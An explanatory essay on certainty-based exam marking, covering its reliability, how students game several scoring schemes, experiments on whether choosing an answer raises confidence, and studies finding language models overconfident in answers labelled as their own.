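Certainty-based marking seems to make exam results more reliable. Cronbach's alpha, a standard measure of reliability, is close to 1 when an exam's questions rank the students consistently. In six medical exams with about 350 students each, Gardner-Medwin found an alpha of 0.925 for certainty-based marks and 0.873 for the percentage of right answers. *Analysis of exams using certainty-based marking* (Gardner-Medwin, 2006) reports 0.924 and 0.887 for 17 exams with more than 300 students each.

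Some of the gain in reliability could come from measuring a separate skill, judging one's own confidence. To test this, Gardner-Medwin split each of the 17 exams in half and used the results on one half to predict the number of right answers on the other. Certainty-based marks predicted this measure of ordinary knowledge slightly better, with a correlation of 0.829, compared with 0.814 for the number of right answers on the first half. This difference is much smaller than the rise in reliability, so the separate skill probably explains part of that rise. All these figures come from the scheme's inventor, and the analysis of the 17 exams first adjusted the scores of students whose confidence was poorly calibrated.

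Students' confidence was fairly accurate when they had practiced. In 107 anonymous practice sessions with true-or-false questions, Gardner-Medwin found that 56% of answers at level 1 were right, 71% at level 2 and 83% at level 3. At each of these accuracies, the level chosen earns the most marks on average. Level 3 was only slightly better than level 2, since answers that are right 83% of the time earn an average of 1.47 marks at level 3 and 1.32 at level 2. Four sessions showed clear overconfidence at level 3, which can't be seen in the averages.

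*Certainty-based marking at UCL and Imperial College* (Gardner-Medwin and Curtin, 2006) reports that students tended to be overconfident when they had to pick the best of more than two options. It suggests that students either had less practice with such questions or correctly ruled out some options and then carried that confidence over to their final choice. A student who is sure that three of five options are wrong may feel sure of the answer, even though two options remain.

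One could lower the penalties for such questions, because a student's best answer may be much less than 50% likely to be right. Gardner-Medwin tried penalties of 0, 1 and 4 marks, which move the switching points to 0.5 and 0.75. But across more than 10,000 answers, people with little practice chose levels that matched the original switching points better.

### How students play the marks

Students "cannot cheat by misrepresenting their certainty", as Gardner-Medwin and Curtin write, in the sense that they can't raise their average mark by doing so, but they may also care about risk. At $p=0.85$, level 3 earns 1.65 marks on average and level 2 earns 1.40. To gain the extra quarter mark, a student must accept a 15% chance of losing six marks instead of two. In a study of 190 women and 141 men, Gardner-Medwin found that students used level 3 more cautiously in exams than in practice, with no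 significant difference between the sexes. In the 17 exams, adjusting for underconfidence raised the score by more than 2% on 18% of papers, and adjusting for overconfidence did so on 3.1%.

Leclercq and Poumay saw students at the University of Liège in Belgium adjust their stated certainty more openly to suit the marking scheme. Their students state one of six degrees of certainty, from 0% to 100%. Under an earlier scheme with 12 marks, some students always stated 60% because they thought it earned the best marks for the least risk. Under a proper scoring rule, always stating 60% can't score higher on average than honest reporting, but it can still appeal to a student who wants to avoid large losses or save effort.

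Leclercq and Poumay switched to a simpler scheme, which adds at most three bonus points to an exam score out of 20. Students get one point if their average certainty on right answers is above 50%, one if their average certainty on wrong answers is below 50%, and a third if they earn both and the two averages differ by more than 20 percentage points.

The new scheme doesn't reward honesty either. Suppose a student is rightly 80% sure of 20 answers and 60% sure of another 20. Reporting these certainties should give an average of 71% on right answers and 67% on wrong ones, which earns one bonus point. If the student exaggerates by stating 100% instead of 80%, and 0% instead of 60%, the averages should become 57% and 33%, which earns all three points.

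The second bonus can even reward a deliberate mistake, because it depends only on a student's average certainty in wrong answers, which the student can lower by adding wrong answers at 0%. For example, a student might expect eight wrong answers out of 40, with an average certainty of 53%. A ninth wrong answer at 0% lowers that average to 47% and earns a bonus point. Wrong answers also lose a quarter of a mark, so changing a right answer to a wrong one lowers the score by 0.625 points out of 20, which is less than the bonus adds.

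A newer version of certainty-based marking comes close to the same problem. In *Optimisation of certainty-based assessment scores*, Gardner-Medwin (2013) proposes reporting accuracy plus a small bonus, because students dislike getting a certainty-based score of 50% when they answered 80% of the questions correctly. The bonus is one tenth of the difference between a student's average mark and the mark the student would have got by using one suitable certainty level throughout. Across 17 exams, the correlation between scores on two halves of an exam was 0.80 for accuracy alone, 0.86 with the bonus and 0.87 for the original certainty-based marks.

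The mark subtracted in this bonus depends on the student's own accuracy. Suppose a student gets 90 of 100 questions right, so the suitable level is 3. Changing a right answer at level 1 to a wrong one lowers accuracy and the average mark by 0.01 each, but it lowers the subtracted mark by 0.09. With a factor of one tenth, the final score falls by 0.002, but with a factor above one eighth it would rise, and the student would gain by answering wrongly.

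### Whether choosing an answer raises confidence in it

Certainty-based marking gives students no reason to pick a bad answer, but they may still misjudge how likely a good one is to be correct. Suppose that choosing A makes a student feel 85% sure of it when its true probability is 60%. The student picks level 3 and expects 1.65 marks, but gets −0.6 on average. Level 1 would have averaged 0.6. The student loses marks through overconfidence, even though the scoring rule rewards the right choice here.

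Under the Brier score alone, by contrast, even a student with perfect judgment would do best to write nonsense. A correctness reward removes that incentive, but no proper scoring rule can stop a person or a model from becoming too confident after choosing. If a model's confidence is always too high by about the same amount, a developer can lower the stated numbers afterward, but this can't recover a good answer that the model never gave.

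According to the theory of cognitive dissonance, people find an option more attractive once they have chosen it, so psychologists had reason to expect that choosing an answer would raise confidence in it. Ronis and Yates (1987), in *Components of probability judgment accuracy*, tested this with general-knowledge questions and upcoming basketball games. Chow (1999), in *The Effects of Choice and Ego-Involvement on Confidence Judgments*, describes the design. Each of the 128 students used one of three methods. Some chose one of two answers and rated it from 50% to 100%, and others chose an answer and rated it from 0% to 100%. The rest used the 0% to 100% scale to rate an answer that the researchers had already circled. The researchers told this last group that a coin toss had decided which answer to circle.

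The result was the opposite of what Ronis and Yates expected. Overconfidence, the average confidence minus the share of right answers, was 9.8 percentage points for students who chose an answer and used the full scale, and 16.5 points for students who rated a circled answer. Students who chose an answer and used the half scale fell in between.

Part of this gap may come from how the researchers processed the ratings. When a student rated a circled answer below 50%, the researchers counted this as choosing the other answer with the remaining probability. Suppose a student has no idea and states 30% or 70% at random. For a circled answer, both ratings become 70% while accuracy stays at 50%, so the student appears overconfident by 20 points. For a chosen answer on the full scale, the ratings average 50% and the overconfidence is zero. The half scale cuts off low ratings, which would put its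 overconfidence between the other two, as Ronis and Yates found. But the circle itself also raised ratings above those the choosing groups gave the same answers, perhaps because students doubted that the circles were random.

*The effect of choosing on confidence in choice* (Sniezek, Paese and Switzer, 1990) added a group of students who saw no circled answer and rated, without answering a question, how likely they were to get it right. According to Chow, all the groups among the 104 students were overconfident, but those who chose an answer were the least overconfident and those who rated a circled answer were the most. The choosers also got more answers right, which lowers overconfidence even if confidence stays the same. Asking for the probability of being wrong instead of right made no difference.

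Both teams explained this after the fact by suggesting that a circled answer draws attention to the reasons in its favor, while choosing makes people compare the options. Consistent with this, an earlier experiment by Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff found that students were much less overconfident when they wrote down reasons for and against both answers before choosing. Later attempts to reproduce that result had mixed success.

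Chow also describes a 1998 experiment by Scherer and De La Castro with the opposite outcome. Students who chose their own answers were more confident, more overconfident and less well calibrated than students who rated circled answers. The two groups took about the same time, which counts against the idea that choosing makes people think harder. In Chow's own experiment, rating circled answers led to more overconfidence than choosing did, but only among students whose instructions were meant to make them care about their performance.

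Three of the four experiments found less overconfidence after choosing, but none of them isolates the effect of choosing. A circled answer is a suggestion, so a student who rates one isn't a neutral judge. The group without circles in the study by Sniezek and colleagues comes closest to a neutral comparison, and it too was more overconfident than the choosers. But those students rated their general chance of success rather than a particular answer.

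### Language models and their first answers

Language models allow a cleaner test than people do, because a researcher can hide a model's first answer by leaving it out of the next prompt, whereas a person would remember it. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) used this method. A model chose an answer, received advice from a second model and then answered again, with its first answer either visible or hidden. The question and the advice could stay the same, so comparing the two conditions shows the effect of seeing the first answer.

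The experiment covered two sizes of Google's Gemma 3, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview, and a DeepSeek model, all since replaced by newer models. Most answered 500 questions in each condition, but the smaller Gemma answered 2,000 and o1-preview answered 150. The paper reports that models are overconfident in their initial choices but underconfident when criticized, so a model that holds to its first answer may not defend it against an objection.

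*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* separates the effect of presenting an answer as the model's own from the effect of the model preferring that answer. A model was more confident in the four options of a question when they appeared as its own answers than when a user supplied them. Since it can't have preferred all four, the label alone was enough to raise its confidence.

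Most of the experiments on people found the reverse, but the comparisons differ. The students rated either an answer they had chosen or one that a researcher had circled. The models rated the same options under two labels, without the extra thought that choosing may involve. A developer could reduce overconfidence by having a model rate its answer in a new prompt that attributes the answer to someone else, but some would remain, because the models were overconfident under both labels.
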